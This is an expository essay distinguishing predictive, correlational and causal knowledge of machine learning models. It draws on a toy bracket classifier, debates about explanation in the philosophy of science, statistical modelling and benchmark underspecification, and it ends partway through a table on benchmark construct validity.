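# Prediction, correlation and causal mechanism as levels of knowledge about machine learning systems

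## Three kinds of knowledge about a trained model

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples. Its builders choose the general form of a program and a procedure for adjusting it, and after many small adjustments the program does its job by rules that nobody wrote down. People can learn to forecast what such a system will do, find out which features of its input or interior vary with what it does, or work out the causal mechanism that produces its behaviour. These three kinds of knowledge need different evidence, and a person may have one without the others, although in ordinary speech all three are called "understanding" the system.

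### Networks and data

Most such systems today are neural networks. A network turns an input, written as a list of numbers, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, grouped into layers. The arithmetic uses stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterward. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute on the way from an input to its output, and they differ from input to input. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the chain as a recursion. Slightly simplified, the input x is a₀, layer k computes aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), where fₖ depends on the weights, and the last layer's result is the output y.

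Anyone who has the weights can read all of these numbers, and can also overwrite some of them mid-computation and see how the output changes. But Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading systems keep the weights and training data private, so everyone else has only the outputs.

Training data are the examples used to set a network's weights, often inputs paired with correct answers. Developers hold back other examples as test data, to measure how the network performs on inputs it was not trained on. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training data, and inputs from that source are in-distribution. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution, such as night-time photographs for a network trained on daytime ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks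 with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A model's behaviour is what it outputs over a stated set of inputs, so a claim about its behaviour on daytime photographs does not cover night-time ones.

### A classifier of bracket strings

A toy classifier illustrates the differences. It is a network that sorts strings of round brackets into two classes, valid and invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many "(" as ")". The nesting rule also requires that no ")" comes before its matching "(". Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule requires o(n) = c(n), and the nesting rule adds the requirement that o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n. Every string that passes the nesting rule therefore passes the counting rule, but some strings pass only the counting rule. For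 example, "()" passes both rules, "((" fails both, and ")(" passes only the counting rule.

The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). Half of the million training strings pass both rules and half fail both. The training set deliberately leaves out strings that pass only one rule, such as ")(", and the test set from the same source has none either. A network that counts and a network that checks nesting therefore both score 100%, and the 270 classifiers that Li and colleagues trained included some of each.

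Among all strings made of k opening and k closing brackets, only one in k + 1 nests properly. At a length of 20 symbols, the two rules therefore disagree on ten in eleven of the equal-count strings (167,960 of 184,756), and a perfect test score is no evidence of how the model handles any of them. This is an example of underspecification, in which several models, or several explanations of one model, fit the available data equally well.

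### Forecast, correlation and cause

Predictive knowledge is the ability to forecast a model's behaviour on inputs not yet tried, whatever the basis for the forecast. An engineer who has run one of these classifiers on ten thousand in-distribution strings and seen no mistake can forecast its verdict on the next string of that kind with great confidence. If she had an exact copy of the network, she could forecast every verdict by running the copy, without any idea of the reasons. Her test results alone give her no basis for a forecast about ")(". For that, she would have to try a fair sample of such strings or learn the network's rule in some other way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) states that behavioural benchmarks are evidence of what models do, but leave open how and why they do it.

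Correlational knowledge is knowledge that a named feature of the input or of the model's interior varies with the model's behaviour. On in-distribution strings, the classifier's verdict varies perfectly with both equality of numbers and proper nesting, so testing more such strings cannot distinguish the two. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, to detect whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones as the string is read. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but the network may not use it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines think about representation, gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's internal states may carry the texture of the walls in an easily readable format, although texture makes no difference to the search.

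Causal knowledge comes in two steps. The first, interventional knowledge, is knowing how a model's behaviour changes when somebody deliberately alters part of it. The researcher could take the activations that her probe reads, overwrite them during a run on ")(" with their values from a well-nested string, and see whether the verdict flips from invalid to valid. If it does, and comparable changes elsewhere don't flip it, then altering that part makes a difference to the verdict, at least for the strings she tried.

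Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and give the realistic example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. A researcher who can predict refusal from a layer's activations may claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If she overwrites those activations and the chatbot then refuses, she may claim that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She has still not shown that she has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new ways of bypassing refusal.

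The same flip is consistent with several explanations. In the bracket classifier, the altered part may detect a surplus of closing brackets, it may pass on a result from an earlier layer, or the substituted values may disrupt a later part that detects the surplus. To decide between these, a researcher needs mechanistic knowledge, which means knowing the parts, what each does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. In an invented example, an early part of the network keeps a running tally, adding one for "(" and subtracting one for ")". A later part checks that the tally ends at zero, another checks that it never falls below zero, and the last layer outputs "valid" only if both checks succeed. A researcher can derive specific predictions from this account. If she disables the check on the final tally, so that it always signals success, the network should begin to accept "((" but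 continue to reject ")(".

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide this second step further. They separate three questions: whether a component matters, what it does, and how the components depend on one another. Part of their case comes from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird recovers its song after a while. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies a similarly strict standard to components of language models. Even if a component is important to the behaviour, carries decodable information, and can be restored to reverse the effect of removing it,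 a claim about its role still needs an intervention designed to test that role.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than defined here. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic", which requires a claim about causes inside the network, from a broad sense that covers any study of a network's internals. A probe result is mechanistic only in the broad sense. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) sorts the evidence on machine cognition into behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels, a division close to the one used here. Its mechanistic level, however, concerns whether a model causally uses the information it encodes, which is interventional knowledge in the terms above. The textbook finds that behavioural evidence dominates for every capacity it reviews, and finds almost no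 other evidence for language models acting as agents.

The table sets the levels side by side, with causal knowledge split into its two steps.

| Level | Question answered | Evidence needed | What success licenses | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will the model output on inputs not yet tried? | Correct forecasts on fresh inputs from a stated set | Reliance on further forecasts for that set | The inputs change in kind: a perfect record, then ")(" |
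| Correlational | Which features of the input or the interior vary with the behaviour? | An association that holds on fresh data and beats suitable controls | "This feature varies with the verdict", or "this property is decodable here" | The model makes no use of the feature, or another feature varies along with it |
| Causal, step one: intervention | How does the behaviour change when somebody alters this part? | Controlled alterations, compared with alterations elsewhere | "Altering this part changes the behaviour under the tested conditions" | The alteration upsets other parts, or other parts make up for the loss |
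| Causal, step two: mechanism | Which parts produce the behaviour, what does each do, and how do they work together? | Interventions that separate rival accounts of each part's role and of the links between parts | An explanation of the behaviour, and forecasts of what particular alterations will do | A rival mechanism fits the same results, or the account holds for only some inputs |

The definitions do not guarantee that the kind of knowledge in a later row includes the kinds in earlier rows. The engineer with the exact copy can predict every output but may have neither of the other two kinds of knowledge. A researcher may know that one alteration flips the verdict on ")(" and still be unable to predict the verdict on most other strings. Baker and colleagues give a similar caution about their own levels, which concern whether internal states carry information, are usable, or are actually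 used. They write that the later levels are not necessarily more correct than the earlier ones and need not contain them.

### Whose understanding, and of what

In all of these cases, a person knows something about a network. Questions about AI and understanding are often instead about the network's understanding of its subject or people's use of the network to understand the world.

Researchers disagree about what would show that a model understands its subject, for example that a classifier understands nested brackets. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a fairly modest minimum. The system's internal model must allow sufficiently accurate predictions about the subject, and it must do so because it tracks real features of the subject. How accurate the predictions must be depends on the purpose, so whether a network that only counts brackets could meet the standard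 for nesting depends on which strings it is meant to judge. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed thought that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

Scientists hope to learn about diseases or materials from networks that predict them well. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, separate understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its outputs. They report the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people can understand the phenomenon without knowing every detail of the computation, and add that people still need evidence that the results describe the phenomenon. Accurate prediction alone is not enough evidence. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a model may predict accurately because it has found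 a real causal structure, because it has captured a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or because it relies on an accident of its training data. Hu and colleagues treat even a correctly identified mechanism inside a model as only a source of hypotheses about the outside world, since the model may compute its answers in a way that has little to do with how the data arose.

The main concern here is people's understanding of the model. The other two kinds of knowledge depend on it to some extent, because it is hard to conclude that a network understands nesting, or to trust what it seems to reveal about a disease, without knowing something about what it responds to.

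### Marr's levels of description

Cognitive scientists have their own well-known set of levels, which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for describing any system that processes information. As Ku and colleagues present them, the computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. A computational description of the bracket classifier states its rule. An algorithmic description might mention the running tally, or a different procedure that repeatedly deletes adjacent pairs "()" until none remain, which also determines whether the brackets in a string nest correctly. An implementation-level description identifies particular weights and activations.

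Marr's levels sort descriptions by what they describe, whereas the levels in the table concern how well somebody knows it. Two researchers may give the same computational description, that a network follows the nesting rule, on very different evidence. One may have seen the network reject a few hundred strings like ")(", while the other has a tested account of every part. A probe result about a single neuron belongs to Marr's implementation level but is still only correlational.

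Researchers can also predict a model's behavior before they understand the lower levels. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that because language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4, a 2023 model, behaved as predicted. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Li and colleagues combine the two schemes in another way. They use signs found inside their bracket classifiers to learn about the rule and the algorithm, without claiming that those signs are causes.

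It can also be ambiguous whether Marr's levels apply to the learning process or the finished model. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) brought the levels into machine learning in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that they applied them to the learning process, so that the algorithmic level for a game-playing network was the algorithm that trained it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* applies the levels to the finished model. "The algorithm" of a bracket classifier can therefore mean the procedure that adjusted its weights or the tally that the adjusted weights carry out, and a person may know every line of the training procedure without knowing whether there is a tally.

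## Why philosophers separated prediction from explanation

Philosophers of science debated the difference between predicting an event and explaining it long before large neural networks existed. In 1948, "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" proposed that a prediction and an explanation are the same kind of argument, given at different times. Critics responded with cases in which people could explain an event but could not have predicted it, and others in which they could predict an event without being able to explain it.

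### Explanation as derivation from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands, leaving more room for the mercury, and the mercury's level falls. Then the mercury warms up too, and its level rises because mercury expands much more than glass.

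This explanation combines particular conditions (the tube contains mercury, and it is in hot water) with general laws about how heat spreads and how glass and mercury expand. If C₁, …, Cₖ are the conditions, L₁, …, Lᵣ the laws and E a description of the event, the explanation is an argument of the form:

C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a scientific explanation. The description of what is being explained must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the general laws among those premises, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful".

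A physicist who knew the conditions and the laws beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the drop and the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known to have happened. Their critics called this the symmetry thesis. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) divided it into the claims that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The thesis drew little comment at first. *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a history of the debate, mentions only one major critical article from those years, published in 1957.

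Part of the appeal of the model is that it fits some of the best explanations in physics. Hempel's example is Galileo's work on cannon. Gunners already knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest when it points 45° above the horizontal, so they had predictive knowledge without an explanation. Galileo derived the fact from his laws of motion. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, a shot fired at speed v and angle θ over level ground travels a distance

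R = v² sin(2θ)/g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The sine is greatest when 2θ is 90°, which explains what the gunners had noticed. The formula also implies that shots at 40° and 50° land equally far away, and Galileo thought that perhaps nobody had ever observed this. The same few laws thus explained an old fact and predicted a new one.

### Explanations that could not have served as predictions

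The philosopher Michael Scriven used a medical case to argue against the first half of the thesis. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by saying that he had syphilis. But most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that this patient would not develop it.

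Hempel still defended the first half in 1965. He thought it almost trivially true for deductive explanations, since anyone who knew the premises in time could have predicted the event they logically imply. He also defended a broader principle, that an acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must give good grounds for expecting the event, at least with reasonable probability. By that standard, syphilis alone does not explain paresis. Hempel compares the case to the Irish sweepstakes, which only people with tickets can win, though nobody would explain a man's win by saying that he had bought a ticket.

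Hempel then uses skin cancer to suggest what a fuller explanation might contain. Strong ultraviolet radiation often does not cause skin cancer, but suppose that some people are sensitive to it and always develop cancer after heavy exposure. The exposure and the sensitivity together would then imply the cancer. A doctor with an independent test for the sensitivity could have predicted the cancer, but if the only way to discover the sensitivity is to see whether cancer appears, the doctor learns of it too late. Hempel calls an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of its premises. He denies that such explanations are circular, since a person who asks why something happened already accepts that it did.

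This answer works well when there is a hidden factor to find, but there may not always be one. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) discusses soldiers who watched an American atomic test at close range in 1957. Eight of 2,235 developed leukaemia, fewer than one in 250 but more than normal. Salmon holds that exposure helps explain a soldier's leukaemia because it raised the probability of the disease, even though that probability stayed very low. He adds that some of the physical processes involved may be irreducibly random, in which case no further premise would have made the illness predictable.

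Salmon also reports that Hempel withdrew the demand for high probability in a 1976 afterword. The first half of the symmetry thesis therefore looks secure for deductive explanations, where it adds little, but doubtful for statistical ones. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random may also give answers that can be explained but could not have been predicted. For example, an engineer might trace a rare bad answer to a fault in the network that seldom produces one.

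### Predictions that do not explain

The second half of the thesis has held up less well. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), a history of the dispute, Douglas repeats the best-known counterexample. Anyone who accepts the regularity "when the barometer falls, it rains" can deduce from a falling barometer that rain is coming, but the barometer does not cause the rain. A drop in air pressure lowers the reading and also helps cause the rain.

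The flagpole example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* avoids an objection that a defender could raise to the barometer example, that the regularity about barometers is not a real law because barometers sometimes break. Suppose a pole of height h stands on level ground and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is s = h/tan θ. The same law also gives h = s tan θ, so if the sun is at 45° and the shadow is ten metres long, an observer can correctly conclude that the pole is ten metres high. Both derivations use the same law and meet all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, but only the first is an explanation, because the pole's height accounts for the shadow's length and not the other way round.

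A claim about the height can be a prediction even though the height is not a future event. Douglas treats a claim as a prediction if the person making it does not yet know whether it is true, regardless of when the event took place. Predictive knowledge of a network is similar, since its weights may already determine how it will respond to an untried input.

A third case, from Salmon, concerns relevance. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills have nothing to do with the result.

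Hempel had his own example for the second half of the thesis. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles and let a doctor predict the fever, but few people would say that they explain it. Hempel wondered whether this reluctance came from doubt about the law linking the spots to the fever, since a local injection of a little measles virus might produce spots without the full disease. He also considered predictions that seem to use no laws, such as a forecast of the proportion of heads in the next thousand tosses of a coin based on a long list of earlier tosses. Probability theorists disagreed about whether such forecasts implicitly depend on a statistical law, and Hempel left the second half of the thesis open.

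### What Laplace's demon would lack

Salmon went further and asked whether a being that could predict everything would have complete scientific knowledge. His example was Laplace's demon, a superhuman intelligence described by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The demon knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, so in a deterministic world it could calculate the entire past and future.

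On Hempel's model, to explain an event is to derive it from laws and earlier conditions. Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows every law of nature and the complete state of the universe at one moment, could do this for any event, so on this model it would lack very little. Salmon thought that this overlooked, among other things, the direction of time. The demon can infer yesterday's events from today's state as easily as tomorrow's, but today's state does not explain what happened yesterday. Similarly, people can read a newspaper report and infer details of a car crash that nobody could have predicted an hour beforehand, but the report did not cause the crash.

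Another reason is the difference between causal laws and mere regularities. Sailors knew long before Newton that the tides follow the position and phase of the moon, and could use this to predict them. They did not think they understood the tides, and Salmon agreed, because they knew nothing of the gravitational link. Similarly, the ideal gas law lets one deduce how much air somebody blew into an air mattress from its pressure, volume and temperature, but the state of the mattress afterwards does not explain the blowing.

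So the demon could forecast perfectly and still not know which regularities are causal, or how causes produce their effects. The engineer who predicts every output of a bracket classifier by running an exact copy is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

### From statistical relevance to causal structure

Salmon had first tried to capture what was missing with probabilities. In a group A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

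P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A),

that is, if learning that a member of the group has C changes the probability that it has B. This handles John Jones. Among men the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant.

A barometer reading is highly relevant to rain, so relevance alone doesn't show why the reading fails to explain it. Here Salmon could use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's idea of "screening off". A common cause screens off one of its effects from another if, once we know about the cause, learning about the first effect doesn't change the probability of the second. Salmon's example is colour-blindness in brothers. If one brother is colour-blind, the other is more likely to be. But if we already know that their mother carries the gene, the first brother's condition doesn't change the probability for the second (leaving aside identical twins).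 Similarly, a forecaster who knows the actual air pressure learns nothing more about the rain from a barometer.

By 1978 Salmon had decided that no collection of such probabilities was enough for an explanation. They describe a regularity, which itself needs a causal explanation. In the leukaemia case, distance from the blast is statistically relevant to the disease, but the explanation is complete only when we add that radiation travelled outward from the explosion and made the soldiers' cells more susceptible to the disease.

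Screening-off also turned out to be an unreliable sign of a common cause. When a high-energy photon strikes an electron, their energies afterwards must add up to roughly the photon's original energy. Suppose the collision has a 0.1 probability of giving the photon a particular energy and a 0.1 probability of giving the electron the matching energy. The probability of getting both is also 0.1, because neither occurs without the other. If the collision screened off one from the other, that probability would be 0.01. The collision therefore fails the statistical test, even though it is plainly the common cause of both energies.

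Salmon therefore looked for causation in physical processes. He took another idea from Reichenbach, that a real causal process can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a stone wall keeps the scrape as it drives on. The car's shadow bends as it crosses the wall and then returns to its old shape, so the earlier shadow does not produce the later one, even though one regularly follows the other. In Salmon's view, we explain an event by showing how such processes and their interactions produced it.

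Requiring every explanation to be causal may be too strict. Douglas gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which air force pilots seemed to fly worse after praise and better after criticism. Pilots are praised after unusually good flights and criticised after unusually bad ones, and in both cases the next flight is likely to be closer to the pilot's average. This explanation is statistical, and anyone who insists on a causal one will wrongly conclude that criticism works. Explaining the rain or the leukaemia requires causal knowledge, but some patterns result from how people select and compare cases.

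### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward argued, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003), that a causal explanation shows how an outcome depends on other conditions, meaning how it would have changed if those conditions had changed. The relevant changes are interventions. An ideal intervention alters one condition and affects the outcome only through that condition.

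The earlier examples are now easy to resolve. Pushing the barometer's needle down does not change the weather. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole's height. John Jones would not become pregnant if he stopped taking his pills. The patient with paresis would not have developed it if he had never caught syphilis, so citing syphilis answers one important what-if question, even though it gave his doctor no reason to expect paresis. This is compatible with Hempel's complaint that the explanation is incomplete, because it does not tell us what would have had to differ for this patient to escape paresis, as most people with syphilis do.

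On Woodward's account, explanation is a matter of degree, since one person may answer more of these questions than another. His account also makes Laplace's demon seem less ignorant than Salmon suggested, because a demon that knew the laws could rerun its calculation from a different starting point and compare the results. The engineer could do the same with her copy of the classifier by changing some of its activations. Doing so would give her interventional knowledge, which she does not get just from having an unaltered copy that always forecasts correctly.

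### Explanations as sources of new predictions

According to Douglas, most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s, and in doing so many had stopped paying attention to prediction at all. She sees a small sign of this change in Hempel's 1965 reprint of the 1948 paper, where he left out the paragraph saying that explanation owes its importance to its potential for prediction.

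Douglas accepts that the symmetry thesis was wrong, but asks why anyone should want explanations. A demon with perfect foresight might have no use for them, as Salmon later conceded, but people have limited minds and face a complicated world. They need explanations to organise what they know and to work out consequences that nobody has checked. She therefore replaces the thesis with a looser condition. A scientific explanation must help people make further testable predictions, even if it would not have allowed anyone to predict the event it explains.

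Hempel's account of the first barometer shows how an explanation can lead to new predictions. Pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet, and Galileo's pupil Torricelli explained this limit by proposing that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of only 34/14 feet, or a little under two and a half. Torricelli tried it and was right. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying the instrument up the Puy-de-Dôme in France. Someone who knew only that the mercury falls before rain would have had no reason to expect either result.

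Douglas thinks that such tests are necessary because the feeling of understanding is unreliable. She cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that overconfidence and hindsight can produce the feeling on their own. Once people know how something turned out, they easily settle on a story they would never have thought of beforehand. Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots gives causes for the spots, but it yields no successful predictions.

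Her condition is more useful for checking explanations than for defining them. The rule that rain follows a falling barometer produces many successful forecasts but does not explain the rain. An account based on air pressure does better because it also covers unusual situations, such as a broken barometer or one in a pressurised cabin. A forecaster who finds that low pressure is not always enough can also add temperature and moisture to the account. The invented tally account of the bracket classifier meets the condition too, since it implied that disabling one check would make the network accept "((" and still reject ")(".

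### The same division in statistics

Statisticians drew a similar distinction from their own practice. In a 2001 article, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Leo Breiman contrasted two ways of working with data. In data modelling, a statistician assumes a fairly simple account of how the data arose, such as a linear equation with random noise, and uses the data to estimate the numbers in it. In algorithmic modelling, the statistician treats the process behind the data as unknown and looks for whatever procedure best predicts data held back for checking. Breiman favoured algorithmic modelling because, if the assumed equation describes nature poorly, conclusions drawn from it may be misleading, however easy it is to interpret. *Comparative Review of Two Scholarly Articles* summarises his view by saying that he preferred an accurate model that nobody can fully explain to a simple one that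 everybody understands but that cannot predict.

Breiman's argument is a good reason to distrust an explanation that predicts badly, but not to treat good prediction as an explanation. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, objects to conflating the two in either direction. She writes that researchers in many fields use statistical models almost entirely for causal explanation and assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. In later lecture slides, *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?*, Shmueli (2019) defines explanatory power as the strength of a relationship in a statistical model and predictive power as the ability to predict new observations accurately. She adds a third aim, description, where the model approximates a distribution or a relationship, which is close to correlational knowledge. In explanatory modelling, the researcher instead starts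 from a causal theory and tests hypotheses drawn from it, so the causal interpretation depends on the theory as well as on the strength of the relationship.

Shmueli's most surprising point is that a wrong model can predict better than the true one. The reason lies in a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance.

The first term, σ², is random noise in the outcome, which no model can remove. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the model's average prediction across all the samples the researcher might have drawn. Variance measures how much the predictions would vary from one sample to the next. A researcher who wants to explain tries above all to keep bias low, so that the model represents the real relationships. For prediction, only the total error matters, so a researcher may accept some bias in exchange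 for a larger reduction in variance.

An invented farm trial illustrates the trade-off. Fertiliser adds 1 kg to a plot's yield, but yields also vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 kg, so σ² is 25. A researcher has m fertilised and m unfertilised plots. The correct model predicts each group's own average, which has no bias and a variance of 25/m. The wrong model leaves out the fertiliser and predicts the overall average for every plot. The expected value of that average differs from each group's true mean by 0.5 kg, so the squared bias is 0.25, but the average is calculated from twice as many plots, so its variance is only 25/(2m).

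| Plots in each group | Expected squared error, correct model | Expected squared error, wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.50 | 26.50 |
| 50 | 25.50 | 25.50 |
| 200 | 25.13 | 25.31 |

With fewer than 50 plots in each group, the wrong model predicts better. In general, it does so when the true effect is smaller than the typical error in estimating it, which happens when effects are small, data are noisy or samples are limited. With enough data, the correct model predicts better.

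A farmer deciding whether to buy fertiliser needs to know what would happen to the yield if they used it. The wrong model wrongly implies that fertiliser makes no difference. The correct model has the right causal structure, but it is also a poor guide when each group has only ten plots, because that is too little evidence to say what the effect is. If the random variation follows a bell curve, fertiliser will appear to reduce the yield in about a third of such trials.

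A model can explain something even if some of its assumptions are false. *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* gives the example of a Newtonian model of a falling ball, which treats the ball and the Earth as points and leaves out air resistance. The model can still explain the fall of a heavy ball over a short distance, because the factors it omits make almost no difference there. The wrong model of the farm trial, by contrast, leaves out the factor the farmer asked about.

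## Predictive knowledge and what a benchmark score licenses

A benchmark score measures a model's success at its task, which can differ from an investigator's success at forecasting the model's answers, or predictive knowledge. A faulty bracket classifier that answers "valid" to every string gets half of a balanced test wrong, but anyone who knows about the fault can forecast all of its answers. A chatbot may answer 90% of a set of exam questions correctly even though nobody can tell beforehand which ones it will miss.

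### Standards for forecasting a model

An investigator should commit to her forecasts before she sees the model's outputs, because it is easy to find a pattern in known results. She should test the forecasts on inputs she didn't use to form them, and state which inputs the forecasts cover.

Forecasts in the form of probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that things the forecaster gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Calibration is not enough, though. Suppose the chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 new questions correctly. Anna gave it a 90% chance on every question. Beth had noticed that it struggles with questions that need many steps, so she gave it a 54% chance on 200 of those and a 99% chance on the other 800. It got 108 of the 200 and 792 of the 800 right. Both women were perfectly calibrated, but Beth knew more about the chatbot. A standard measure called the Brier score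 captures the difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability of a correct answer to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better. Anna scores 0.090 and Beth 0.058. Anna's method is a useful baseline, since anyone who knows the chatbot's benchmark score can copy it. An investigator who cannot beat that baseline has not shown that she knows anything about the model beyond its score.

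The score does support one forecast by itself. If the test questions are a random sample from some source, the model should do about as well on other questions from that source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a contract about average performance. For a model that gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is a little under one percentage point for a score of 90% on 1,000 questions. A one-point lead over another model on such a test could therefore easily be luck.

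### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with nearly the same benchmark score can differ much more in their accuracy on altered images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones.

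On average, two copies also gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images, despite their almost identical scores. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. A larger classifier, first trained on far more images, was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied much more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

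D'Amour and colleagues attribute this variation to underspecification, which they distinguish from cases where the training data reward the wrong behaviour. One classifier of skin lesions, for example, relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may have carried information missing from the rest of the picture. If so, a model needed them to get the best possible test score, and any well-trained copy should share the fault. When a procedure is underspecified, some copies may behave well in a new setting and others badly, and we can't tell which from their test scores. Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers are a later and more extreme case.

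The same pattern appeared in medicine, though the evidence varied in strength. Among 1,000 genetic models that predict eye pressure, accuracy for British people was only weakly related to accuracy for other people (a rank correlation of 0.135). Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions differed in how well they handled particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested.

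In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for alternative solutions to a task. In one experiment, each image was a collage of a handwritten digit, a digit from a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Each of the four pictures came from one of two classes. During training, all four matched the correct label, so a model could learn the task from any of them. Standard training produced a model that used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It was 99.8% accurate on test collages where only that digit matched the label, but about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, where only one of the other pictures matched.

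To find the other solutions, Teney and colleagues trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. A model's input gradient, ∇f, lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For models f₁ and f₂ the penalty was

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, so that the models respond to unrelated changes in the image. This penalty alone produced models that each depended on one or a few isolated pixels. The researchers therefore added another, which discouraged sensitivity to changes that rarely occur in real images. With both penalties, as few as four models were enough to cover all four pictures.

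Teney and colleagues concluded that investigators cannot identify the best model for out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution scores without further assumptions. A little data from the new setting can replace some of those assumptions. When the researchers trained models to recognise tumours, the best model for one set of unfamiliar hospitals was usually not the best for a second set. But accuracy on a random 1% of the images from the second set, fewer than 1,000 images, had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the rest. Someone forecasting a model's performance in a new hospital may therefore learn more from a few hundred labelled images taken there than from a much larger test elsewhere.

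### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Most people use a benchmark to learn about an ability broader than the test itself. They want to know whether a model that does well on a set of maths problems is good at mathematical reasoning, and so what to expect of it in other mathematical work. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

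Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced new or substantially changed benchmarks, and answered 21 questions about each.

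| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to test | 78.2% |
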